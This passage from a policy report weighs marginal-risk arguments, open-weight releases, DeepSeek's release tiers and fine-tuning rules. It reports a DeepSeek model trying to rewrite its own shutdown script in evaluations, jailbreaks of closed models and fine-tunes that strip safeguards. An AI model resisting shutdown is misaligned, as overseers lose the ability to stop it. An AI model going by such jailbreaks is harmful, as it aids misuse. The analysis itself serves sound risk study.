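A series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add far too much, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. Suppose each new model raises the risk by 5% over the level the previous one left. After ten releases, the total is

100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163.

The risk has risen by about 63%, although every developer could show that its own model added only 5%.

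The marginal test misses risk that builds up over several releases, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Imagine a rule that blocks any release that adds more than 5% to the existing risk. A model that would raise the risk from 100 to 110 fails. But if another model first raises it to 105, the same model adds only 4.8% and passes. Developers release new versions every few months, so they will often take the intermediate step without intending to get around the rule.

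Imprecise measurement makes the problem worse. Current tests probably can't detect a 5% rise in risk, so evaluators could report ten times in a row that a model is no more dangerous than its predecessors, within the margin of error, and miss that risk is rising.

A regulator could instead freeze the baseline, for example by comparing every release in a given year with the models available on January 1. If the rule allowed a 10% rise in risk over the year and each release added 5%, the second release would break it, because the two increases compound to 10.25%. But the second developer would have to stop mainly because of what the first had done.

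The 63% is not a forecast, because defenders also improve and a new model adds no risk if attackers are content with the old one. If defenders reduced the risk by 3% after each release, ten releases would raise it by about 20%. If they reduced it by 5% each time, it would fall slightly overall. Defenders seem more likely to sustain such reductions in software than in biology. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that open-weight models can help defenders but lower the net risk only if defences spread faster than the models' abilities and attackers' access to them. They advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the level at which a release becomes unacceptable.

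### A ceiling on absolute risk

The usual remedy for accumulation is to add an absolute ceiling to the marginal test. A developer may not proceed if total risk, or dangerous ability, would exceed the ceiling, however little its own model adds. With a ceiling of 125 in the ten-release example, the first four releases pass, but the fifth fails because it would raise the total to about 128.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the risks can be sufficiently managed. It makes no exception for a developer whose rivals are just as dangerous. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes that passage and advises developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk.

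The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 also set a limit on catastrophic risk. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the rewritten policy, the first version matched each capability level with the protections needed to keep that risk acceptable.

Tse and colleagues add an upper limit to their marginal test. If a model crosses a "red line", such as one for cyberattack or biological threats, its developer should suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again. They argue that the measured ability that counts as crossing a threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can modify an open-weight model and its developer can't supervise its use. By this reasoning, a company might safely offer an ability through a monitored service when publishing a model with the same ability would be unacceptable.

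A ceiling on total risk works badly once other developers' models have exceeded it. If the ceiling is 105 and public models have already raised the risk to 110, no closed developer can lower it to 105 by pausing. The rule would forbid a new closed model that adds 1 point, and even one that lowers the risk by helping defenders more than attackers, while the public models that exceeded the ceiling stay in circulation. Anthropic's worry about pausing alone is a version of this objection. The objection is strong against a ceiling that binds a single company but weaker against a law that binds every developer, since the law could at least stop the next open release from raising the risk further.

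Comparing two models is easier than measuring the total risk from all AI models, because evaluators can run the same tests on both and many faults in the tests will affect both results. Nobody can measure that total, so practical ceilings apply to what a model can do, which evaluators can test at least roughly. But whether an ability is tolerable depends on how good a society's defences are, so Tse and colleagues recommend weighing a model's abilities, likely users and setting together against those defences. That is sensible, but it gives a developer under commercial pressure plenty of room to decide that the defences are good enough.

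A shared ceiling on risk also raises a fairness problem. The first developers to release models use up the allowed risk, and later ones have to stop because of risk they didn't create. An established company with poor safeguards could shut out a newcomer with excellent ones.

These objections count against a ceiling that automatically stops every closed developer. They count much less against a ceiling on irreversible steps, especially publishing weights, or on training a model more dangerous than any that exists. If a closed model only matches what people can already download, breaching the ceiling could trigger milder duties than having to stop. Other companies could copy two such duties from Anthropic's policy, which requires the company to acknowledge publicly that the absolute risk is significant and to get the board's approval before proceeding on a marginal-risk argument.

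### When the argument holds

The marginal-risk argument is sound when the new model has the same dangerous ability, kind of access, safeguards and users as the model already public. Real comparisons seldom match in every respect, but some mismatches strengthen the argument, such as when the new model is less capable or has better safeguards.

Safeguards make the biggest difference. Suppose unrestricted access to some ability raises the risk from 100 to 110, and a closed service's safeguards would prevent 80% of that increase. Access through the closed service would then raise the risk only to 102.

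| Order of release | Risk after the first release | Risk after the second | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service, then open weights | 102 | 110 | 8 |
| Open weights, then closed service | 110 | 110 | 0 |

An open-weight developer who says "closed companies already offer this" is comparing bare weights with a supervised service, and may be adding most of the risk. The argument is much stronger when a closed developer points out that anyone can already download a comparable model. The proposal by Tse and colleagues to base scrutiny on the closed frontier has the same weakness as the open-weight developer's argument, because an open-weight model well below that frontier could still be the most capable model that people can run unsupervised. Their stricter thresholds for open-weight models partly compensate for this, but the level of scrutiny should depend mainly on the comparison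 with other open-weight models.

The zero in the second row is correct only if everyone who would misuse the closed service could use the open weights instead. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published tricks, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Only the better-equipped groups can run and retrain the largest open-weight models. A closed chatbot that works on any phone may therefore give ordinary users a capability that is new to them, even if a criminal group has had it for months.

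That gap can close quickly, because a professional team can strip an open-weight model's safeguards and publish the result for others to download. Before a closed developer claims that its own model adds no risk, it should find out whether such a version exists and whether an ordinary user could run it, on rented hardware if necessary.

### When it fails

A small gain in ability can cause a large rise in risk. The AI Security Institute's simulated network attack had 32 steps. Suppose a model has to complete every step on its first try and has the same chance of success each time. A model with a 95% chance per step completes the whole attack 19% of the time, and one with a 99% chance completes it 72% of the time. On a test of single steps, the second model's developer could honestly report a gain of only 4 points. Real attackers can retry failed steps, which reduces this difference, but developers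 still need to test complete attacks to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold defined in terms of them.

A comparison made on release day can go out of date as well. Tse and colleagues use DeepSeek's R1 as an example. Its better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can bypass its safeguards, and later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. They want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change, including new training methods, better agent tools, or a different kind of release. A closed developer whose argument depends on a public model should do the same whenever it improves its own model, which may by then be far ahead of the public one.

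The argument also fails when the baseline includes models that nobody has released yet. A developer may say that a rival is about to publish an equivalent, so its own release changes nothing. Even if the rival does publish in four months, releasing now exposes the public to the ability for four extra months. And the rival might not publish. Suppose there is a 70% chance that an open equivalent arrives in exactly four months and a 30% chance that none arrives within a year. Over that year, releasing now adds on average

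0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4 months

of public access to the ability, if the model's own safeguards count for nothing. Treating the rival's model as already public would put the figure at zero.

Such forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers each expect the other to release within weeks, each can cite the other's plans to justify its own release, although each might have waited if it had expected the other to wait. A board should count a model in the baseline only once people can use it, and treat an expected model as a reason to prepare defences.

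Finally, the marginal-risk argument applies only to harms for which one model can substitute for another, so it does not cover sabotage by a model inside its own developer's company. Anthropic can still argue that pausing its own research would leave the lead to less careful rivals, but that is a claim about competition between developers, which requires evidence of how far behind those rivals are and what they would do with the lead. A public model's test scores can provide only a small part of that evidence.

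## Deciding whether the pause covers further open releases

Nobody can withdraw weights that are already public, but a developer can still withhold the weights of its next model, and a government can sometimes order it to. If a triggered pause stops closed releases but allows open ones, the first model above the threshold to reach the public may be one whose safeguards users can remove.

### Four ways to treat a new release

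Leaving open releases alone helps keep prices down. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index at a cost of $0.68 per task, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. Organisations can also run open models privately on their own machines, as Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* points out. Researchers can rerun an experiment on the same weights years later without asking the developer. (Privacy isn't automatic. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, a researcher named Landay warns that models of unclear origin might "phone home" with users' data, though the software around the weights would have to do the sending.)

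A rule that stopped only the few most dangerous releases would preserve most of these benefits, at least at first. But models that are better at programming also tend to be better at hacking. In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber ability developed "faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. Unless regulators raised the rule's hacking threshold as defences improved, it could eventually keep every good new coding model closed.

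A less permissive rule would let developers publish only models weaker than the best public model. Universities and small companies could keep publishing, and evaluators could check compliance by running two models through the same tests. The comparison has to cover each dangerous skill separately and account for who can run the model. A weaker model that fits on a home computer could give a dangerous skill to people who could never have run the stronger one. The rule also lets risk build up over a series of releases unless the regulator freezes the baseline.

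Requiring a delay and outside tests makes sense because a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is too dangerous to publish, and three months of testing would catch the danger half the time. The delay then has a 5% chance of preventing the harm. If each month without the model costs its users one unit of benefit, the delay costs 3 units and is worthwhile if the harm would exceed

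3 / (0.10 × 0.50) = 60 units.

If the tests catch the danger only one time in ten, the harm would have to exceed 300 units to justify a delay. A delay with poor tests is therefore hard to justify unless defenders use the time to fix things. Even with good tests, a delay achieves little if nobody can refuse the release afterwards.

The strictest of the four rules would bar developers from publishing the weights of models above the threshold but let them offer those models through their own services. Customers would get most of a model's usefulness, while the developer could monitor them and shut the service down. Customers with confidential data could not run the model privately, and a developer short of chips might be unable to meet demand. Safeguards on hosted models can also fail, although the developer can patch a model after it is jailbroken. Far.ai, a nonprofit, got past the safeguards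 of two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Whether the pause covers a new open release should depend mainly on what people can already download. If the model is above the threshold and would be the most dangerous one in public hands, the case for barring publication is strong. If it only matches a public model at hacking, barring it would achieve little, and a delay with outside tests is more proportionate. Biology calls for more caution, because the tests are poor and we can't patch human bodies the way we patch software.

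### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments.

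Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by having it practise on cyber tasks, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at exploiting flaws rose further than the company intended. The same article lists Z.ai's subscriptions and programming interface as ways to use GLM-5.3 while the weights were still pending, so the delay did not prevent all use of the model.

Z.ai presented the release as good for defenders. It opened a disclosure site crediting its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote. In the same post, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

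Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on August 17 by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the best available would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before. Others doubted the alarm because of the British and American evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choosing on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the best closed models, without their safeguards, did so on 20 on average. GLM-5.3 later did so on eight tasks in the Japanese test, so the July result is reassuring only about Kimi K3.

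Z.ai eventually published two versions of GLM-5.3, so accounts of the release can be confusing. The weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, came out first, under the permissive MIT licence. People had already been using Flash on hosting platforms under the name Ox Alpha, though Z.ai had not confirmed that it was the developer. The full GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, followed. CAISI had classed it as an open-weight model by September 17, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) described it as downloadable on October 22. Z.ai had planned to release it around August 28, but the model card gives no release date, so it is unclear whether it did. The card has recorded about 410,000 downloads in one month.

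Two weeks gave security partners time to find and fix some flaws, but governments needed longer to publish their test results. CAISI's assessment appeared 34 days after the announcement and the Japanese institute's after 77 days, though they might have been quicker with earlier access to the weights. The extra work on safeguards seems to have had little lasting effect, because evaluators found that the published model's safeguards gave little protection. Z.ai announced a period of time, but a delay is more useful if the developer names in advance a test result that would make it withhold the weights.

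### Whether open weights help defenders more

Hugging Face, which distributes most of the world's open-weight models, has used one for defence. After the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the company said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests.

Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, calls this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Papadatos says attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, he says a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware crew, which can change its tactics in a week.

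In SaferAI's own tests, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it. Such refusals make closed models harder for attackers to misuse, but they also made those models useless to Hugging Face during its investigation.

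The episode is good evidence that defenders need capable models that won't refuse them. Closed developers could meet some of that need by giving vetted investigators a version with fewer restrictions. But victims would have to join such a program before an attack. They might also not want to send evidence of a break-in to an outside company, and Hugging Face would have had particular reason to hesitate to send it to OpenAI.

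The episode is weaker evidence for publishing a model that is much better at attacks. Investigating a breach mostly means reading logs and reconstructing what happened, and GLM-5.2 could help with that despite being far behind the best closed models at exploiting flaws. A stronger model would also help some organisations more than others. A software company can use it to find and fix bugs in its own product, while a hospital has to wait for the fix and then install it. Papadatos's objection applies mainly to organisations like the hospital.

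In *An open letter to Dario*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposes a law requiring any company that offers a model to the public to publish its weights. Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on the day it released the model. Models that companies used only internally would be exempt. Gold argues that the leading companies will help write any other regulation, because nobody else understands the technical details well enough, and that the result will protect their profits without slowing them down.

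Gold's rule would be simple to enforce and might well slow development, since a company that had to give away its best product would have less to spend on the next one. But it would immediately give the public unsupervised access to every dangerous ability a company sold, and it would encourage companies to keep their best models for internal research, where a model can do much of the damage that a pause is meant to prevent. The worry that regulation favours large companies is reasonable, and it is a reason to base any limit on publication on a model's measured abilities rather than on whether its developer is an approved company.

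### DeepSeek's three levels

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that sets conditions for its open releases. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek remains committed to open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), but it now approves hosted access and publication separately, so a model cleared for its website may not qualify for download.

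For each of the four risks, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models available through a controlled interface. According to 赵's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), the company sets the level separately for each risk, regardless of overall ability, so a mediocre model that is unusually good at hacking still faces the stricter conditions for that risk.

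A model at level L1 is weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek may host an L1 model and publish its weights once it passes the ordinary safety assessment.

At L2, the model matches or beats the strongest open model but is still below the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must then do a red-line analysis, which compares the remaining risk with a level the company considers unacceptable. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists three further conditions. DeepSeek must apply safety measures, preferring those that still work after publication. It must finish testing the model without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages. Its ethics committee must explicitly approve the release.

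L3 covers models that match or beat the leading closed ones. DeepSeek may not publish their weights unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin, which the company must document internally. The committee must also approve these releases. If the risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

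DeepSeek runs the tests without guardrails on every model it plans to publish, because the filters on its own service don't come with the weights. In November, an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them. Testing only the hosted service would have greatly understated how often the downloadable model does this.

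DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek also requires the people who test models to be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. These arrangements are sensible, but a committee of employees isn't an outside check, and the company hasn't promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

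Other developers can change a model's level without DeepSeek changing anything. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 50 on an invented scale of hacking ability.

| Best open model | Best closed model on offer | DeepSeek's model | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60 | L2 | Red-line analysis and committee approval |
| 52 | 60 | L1 | Ordinary assessment |
| 45 | 50 | L3 | Documented safety margin and committee approval |

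In the first row, DeepSeek needs its committee's approval. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 52, DeepSeek can publish its own model, unchanged, under its ordinary procedure. If the red line is at 48, both models are above it, but DeepSeek no longer has to do the red-line analysis that would show this. The strictest check therefore stops applying when open models in general have become dangerous. The ordinary assessment might still stop the release, since DeepSeek has promised not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

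In the last row's scenario, closed developers stop releasing better models when the best one available scores 50, and DeepSeek's model would count as L3. DeepSeek's rule loosens as closed developers race to release better models, so a pause would tighten it. The pause would have this effect only if DeepSeek kept its policy once the policy started to hurt the company, and the policy doesn't limit Moonshot or anyone else.

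DeepSeek could fix most of this by requiring a red-line analysis at every level. It already asks assessors to record how much a model adds to the risk, both alone and cumulatively, so they could use that record to notice when several small increases add up to a large one. Even as written, the policy goes further than Z.ai's delay, because a model can fail and stay unpublished.

### What the rules say about open models

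The European Union has the strongest rules. Its AI Act exempts most free and open-source models from some of the paperwork required for other general-purpose models. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission can also classify a model trained with fewer calculations as a systemic risk because of its abilities. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, and it can require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are of little use once the weights are published, so the Commission would need to restrict an open-weight model before its release.

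The EU rules apply to foreign developers that put models on the European market. A Chinese company could respond with a licence that excludes Europe, but Europeans could still download the weights from elsewhere.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and has no exemption for open weights. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release one and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, so a developer that makes every required disclosure can still release a dangerous one.

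A rough calculation suggests that California's threshold misses some capable open models. Training takes about 6 calculations per active parameter for each token of training text. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its parameters at a time, so it would have to train on

10²⁶ / (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 417 trillion tokens

to reach the threshold. Open-weight developers that disclose the figure have usually reported tens of trillions. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but GLM-5.3 may well fall below the line despite its skill at hacking. Europe's lower threshold corresponds to about 42 trillion tokens, so the same model could be close to it.

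New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also covers both open and closed models. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, New York instead adopted disclosure rules closer to California's, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The final law doesn't give the state a general power to pause an open release either.

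White House arrangements are voluntary. The framework reported in August provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models, and reportedly did not cover open models at that point. Axios reported the same month that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A framework limited to closed models leaves out the models for which review matters more in preventing misuse, because open developers can't correct a mistake after release as closed developers can.

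Graham Webster of Stanford says China's existing rules for generative AI focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. But on October 16, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through a programming interface. DeepSeek draws a similar distinction between publishing a model and hosting it.

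China's draft export controls would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). If officials treat publishing weights as an export, Z.ai might need permission to publish GLM-5.3's successor, or be unable to publish it. The final list is pending, but advance registration for some transfers has applied since October 16, EconoTimes reports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as part of the commerce ministry's routine trade management. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads it as a sign that Beijing can cut off its open models but isn't doing so now.

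### Developers outside an American pause

Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all Chinese, so American law can't require them to keep their weights private. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers at 15.8%, according to Stanford research covered in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*. By spring 2026, Hugging Face put the Chinese share at 41%. The two counts may use different methods, but China's lead has grown.

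An American rule against publishing anything better than the best public model would therefore stop very little at present. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability and would probably be allowed. The rule is still worth having because it would start to matter if an American company wanted to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones. A stricter rule, barring every open release above the threshold, would stop American developers from matching Chinese models that people could still download. It would do little to prevent misuse and would push users towards Chinese models.

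Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that open releases attract attention, investment and talent. They also help companies that lack the chips to serve many customers while training the next model. The companies can still sell subscriptions and hosted access, and Alibaba has sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host its models. A developer might stop publishing if it found a more profitable way to sell its best models. Alibaba, for example, kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed for a while.

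Only an agreement with China could apply directly to most of the leading open-weight developers. Webster thinks Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging openness but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster reads the speech as evidence that China has not decided how to balance the two.

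Webster thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests, or a demonstration that AI could help someone make a pathogen, are more likely to change Beijing's mind than the risk of dissidents using open models. Chinese officials may also be waiting because their developers are about six months behind American companies, which will probably encounter new dangers first. A long American pause would weaken that early warning. An agreement would give American officials a chance to share what they had found in American models before asking China to hold back.

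A limit on publication would be easier to monitor than a limit on training, because anyone can see when a company publishes weights, although anonymous uploads would be harder to trace. The two governments would still have to agree on the tests and the threshold. A narrow first agreement could require a delay and joint tests for any model that is better than every public one at hacking or biology. DeepSeek's policy shows that at least one Chinese developer already accepts the principle. But China gains a lot from open releases and would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips.

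Restricting chips can slow the training of the next open model, especially if the rules also cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Restrictions don't affect finished models, and developers can partly get around them with domestic chips, as Z.ai reportedly did for GLM-5.2. Chip shortages may also encourage publication, if Webster is right that companies publish partly because they can't serve enough customers themselves. The United States could instead offer chips on condition that a developer kept its most dangerous weights private. That would give the developer a reason to withhold those weights and the hardware to sell hosted access. But the developer could also use the chips to train a stronger model, and once it had the chips, it might publish the weights anyway.

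Limits on hosting would apply to American cloud companies and download sites regardless of who made the model. A government could require them to wait for test results before offering a new model above the threshold. That would make the model less convenient to use and keep it away from some casual users, who can't easily run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters themselves. Attackers could still download the weights from a foreign site and rent machines abroad, while law-abiding American companies would lose access. A temporary limit is reasonable while evaluators test a new model, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement with the country where the developers are based.

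## Deciding whether to restrict fine-tuning of existing models

Limits on new releases don't stop people from improving a model that is already public. They can take its base model, the version produced by pretraining, and change its skills and behaviour through further training, called post-training. The biggest recent jump in hacking ability among open-weight models came from post-training a base model that was already public.

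### New abilities from an old base model

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 just 59 days after it published the weights of GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the two models share a base and "every gain comes from post-training". These are Z.ai's own figures for the change in hacking ability:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
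| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in two hours) | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 39 | 130 |

The gain is modest at finding flaws, where GLM-5.2 already did well, and very large at exploiting them. Outside evaluators found a similar jump on ExploitBench, so the evidence for the gain doesn't depend on Z.ai's claims, though the explanation for it mostly does.

eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai credited more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments, which are simulated workplaces where the model practises tasks. In a blog post quoted by Constellation Research, the company said it had moved these environments away from coding exercises and towards the work that engineers and researchers really do. Since the model became better at exploiting flaws than Z.ai intended,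 a rule against post-training a model *in order to* attack computers would have missed part of the gain.

A pause on new base models would not have stopped GLM-5.3, even if it had begun the day after GLM-5.2 came out. A rule modelled on Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 would have the same gap, because that delay applies to pretraining but not post-training. OpenAI's August 2026 pause did halt reinforcement learning.

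Post-training doesn't always achieve this much. When OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss further on hacking tasks in 2025, its scores barely changed. The base model presumably limits what later training can add, but it is unclear where that limit lies for the large open-weight models now available. AI agents are also getting better at post-training other models. On PostTrainBench, which measures this ability, Z.ai reports a score of 39.8 for GLM-5.3, up from 31.7 for GLM-5.2.

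### Four activities a rule could cover

Fine-tuning can range from an afternoon's work on one machine to a project costing millions of dollars. A rule has to distinguish between small private fine-tuning runs, large post-training runs, fine-tuning sold as a service, and the publication of modified weights.

Small-scale private fine-tuning is almost impossible to detect. Tse and colleagues say a skilled developer can do it with a single server and publicly available tools, and it can be done offline. Police might find traces on a computer they had seized for some other reason. A ban would stop a hospital from adapting a model to its own records and people from improving models in languages that the big companies neglect. It would also be hard to target at people with bad intentions, because training on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

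A large post-training run leaves more traces than a small one. It can occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks, so a cloud company will know who rented them, and a government can find out who owns a big data centre. Neither will necessarily know what the chips are doing, since serving a popular model can also keep thousands of chips busy. A regulator would probably have to require developers to report large runs, then rely on inspections and whistleblowers to catch those who don't.

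Even a very large modification can escape notice. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without saying so. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this came out only after Moonshot employees examined the model. A ban on large fine-tuning runs would block legitimate products like Composer 2, which Cursor built on another company's base model because it was cheaper.

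Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service are much easier to supervise. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor had used the hosted reinforcement learning platform of Fireworks, a cloud company. A platform like this can check who its customers are, look at their training data, and test the finished model before handing it over. Customers can disguise harmful data, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists reliably detecting disguised data as an open problem. Testing the finished model is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on understanding the data.

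A ban on fine-tuning services would mostly hurt universities and small companies that don't own enough chips to fine-tune models themselves. Tse and colleagues note that these services can override a closed model's safeguards too, so any duty to screen customers should also apply to closed developers that sell fine-tuning of their own models.

Publication is the most visible activity, because anyone can find a modified model on a public download site and the site's operator can test it. Researchers can sometimes identify its base model by comparing weights, though a determined uploader can prevent this. The main difficulty is the number of models. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and hosting sites struggle to find the ones that break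 their rules.

A ban on publishing any modified weights would be far too broad. The model card for GLM-5.3 lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Quantized copies let people run a model on cheaper hardware, and few of those people intend to use it for attacks.

Still, publication is the activity most worth restricting, because it gives a skilled team's work to people who could not have done it themselves. Modified open-weight image models, for example, have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to the same review.

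A triggered pause could reasonably apply the same conditions to publishing a modified model above the threshold as to releasing a new one. Developers doing large post-training runs should have to repeat the dangerous-capability tests during the run and stop if the model crosses the threshold. Companies that sell fine-tuning should screen their customers and test the resulting models. Banning private fine-tuning that nobody can see would achieve little, but governments can still punish people who use the resulting models to commit crimes.

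### Europe's one-third rule

The European Union has already had to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Its AI Act places duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said that a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

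The Commission set the threshold as a fraction because the same amount of new training data takes more computing on a larger model. A fixed limit would have been stricter on people who modify large models than on those who modify small ones. A company above the threshold mostly has duties related to its own changes, such as documenting them and describing the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for such models.

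The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that later training by the original developer is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. By that reading, GLM-5.3 is a continuation of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai made both. Z.ai would keep whatever duties it already had for GLM-5.2, but the rule would not add any, however much more dangerous the model became.

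The rule appears to be unchanged. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the amendments without mentioning a change to it. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises newer official guidance that covers modified models and gives no new threshold.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now fine providers that break the rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. The one-third figure is less firm than those penalties. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has also said its approach may change as technology does.

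Kimi K2.5 shows how much computing the rule allows. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, and rates that estimate as likely rather than certain. One third of this is

5.8 × 10²⁴ / 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Suppose a GPU, the type of chip used for training, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Reaching the line would then take

1.9 × 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 1.3 million GPU-hours.

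That is a thousand GPUs running for about eight weeks. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $2.7 million.

At least one company has probably gone well beyond this. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again for its next model, Composer 2.5, and says that 85% of the model's computing went into additional training. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor added

0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.7 times

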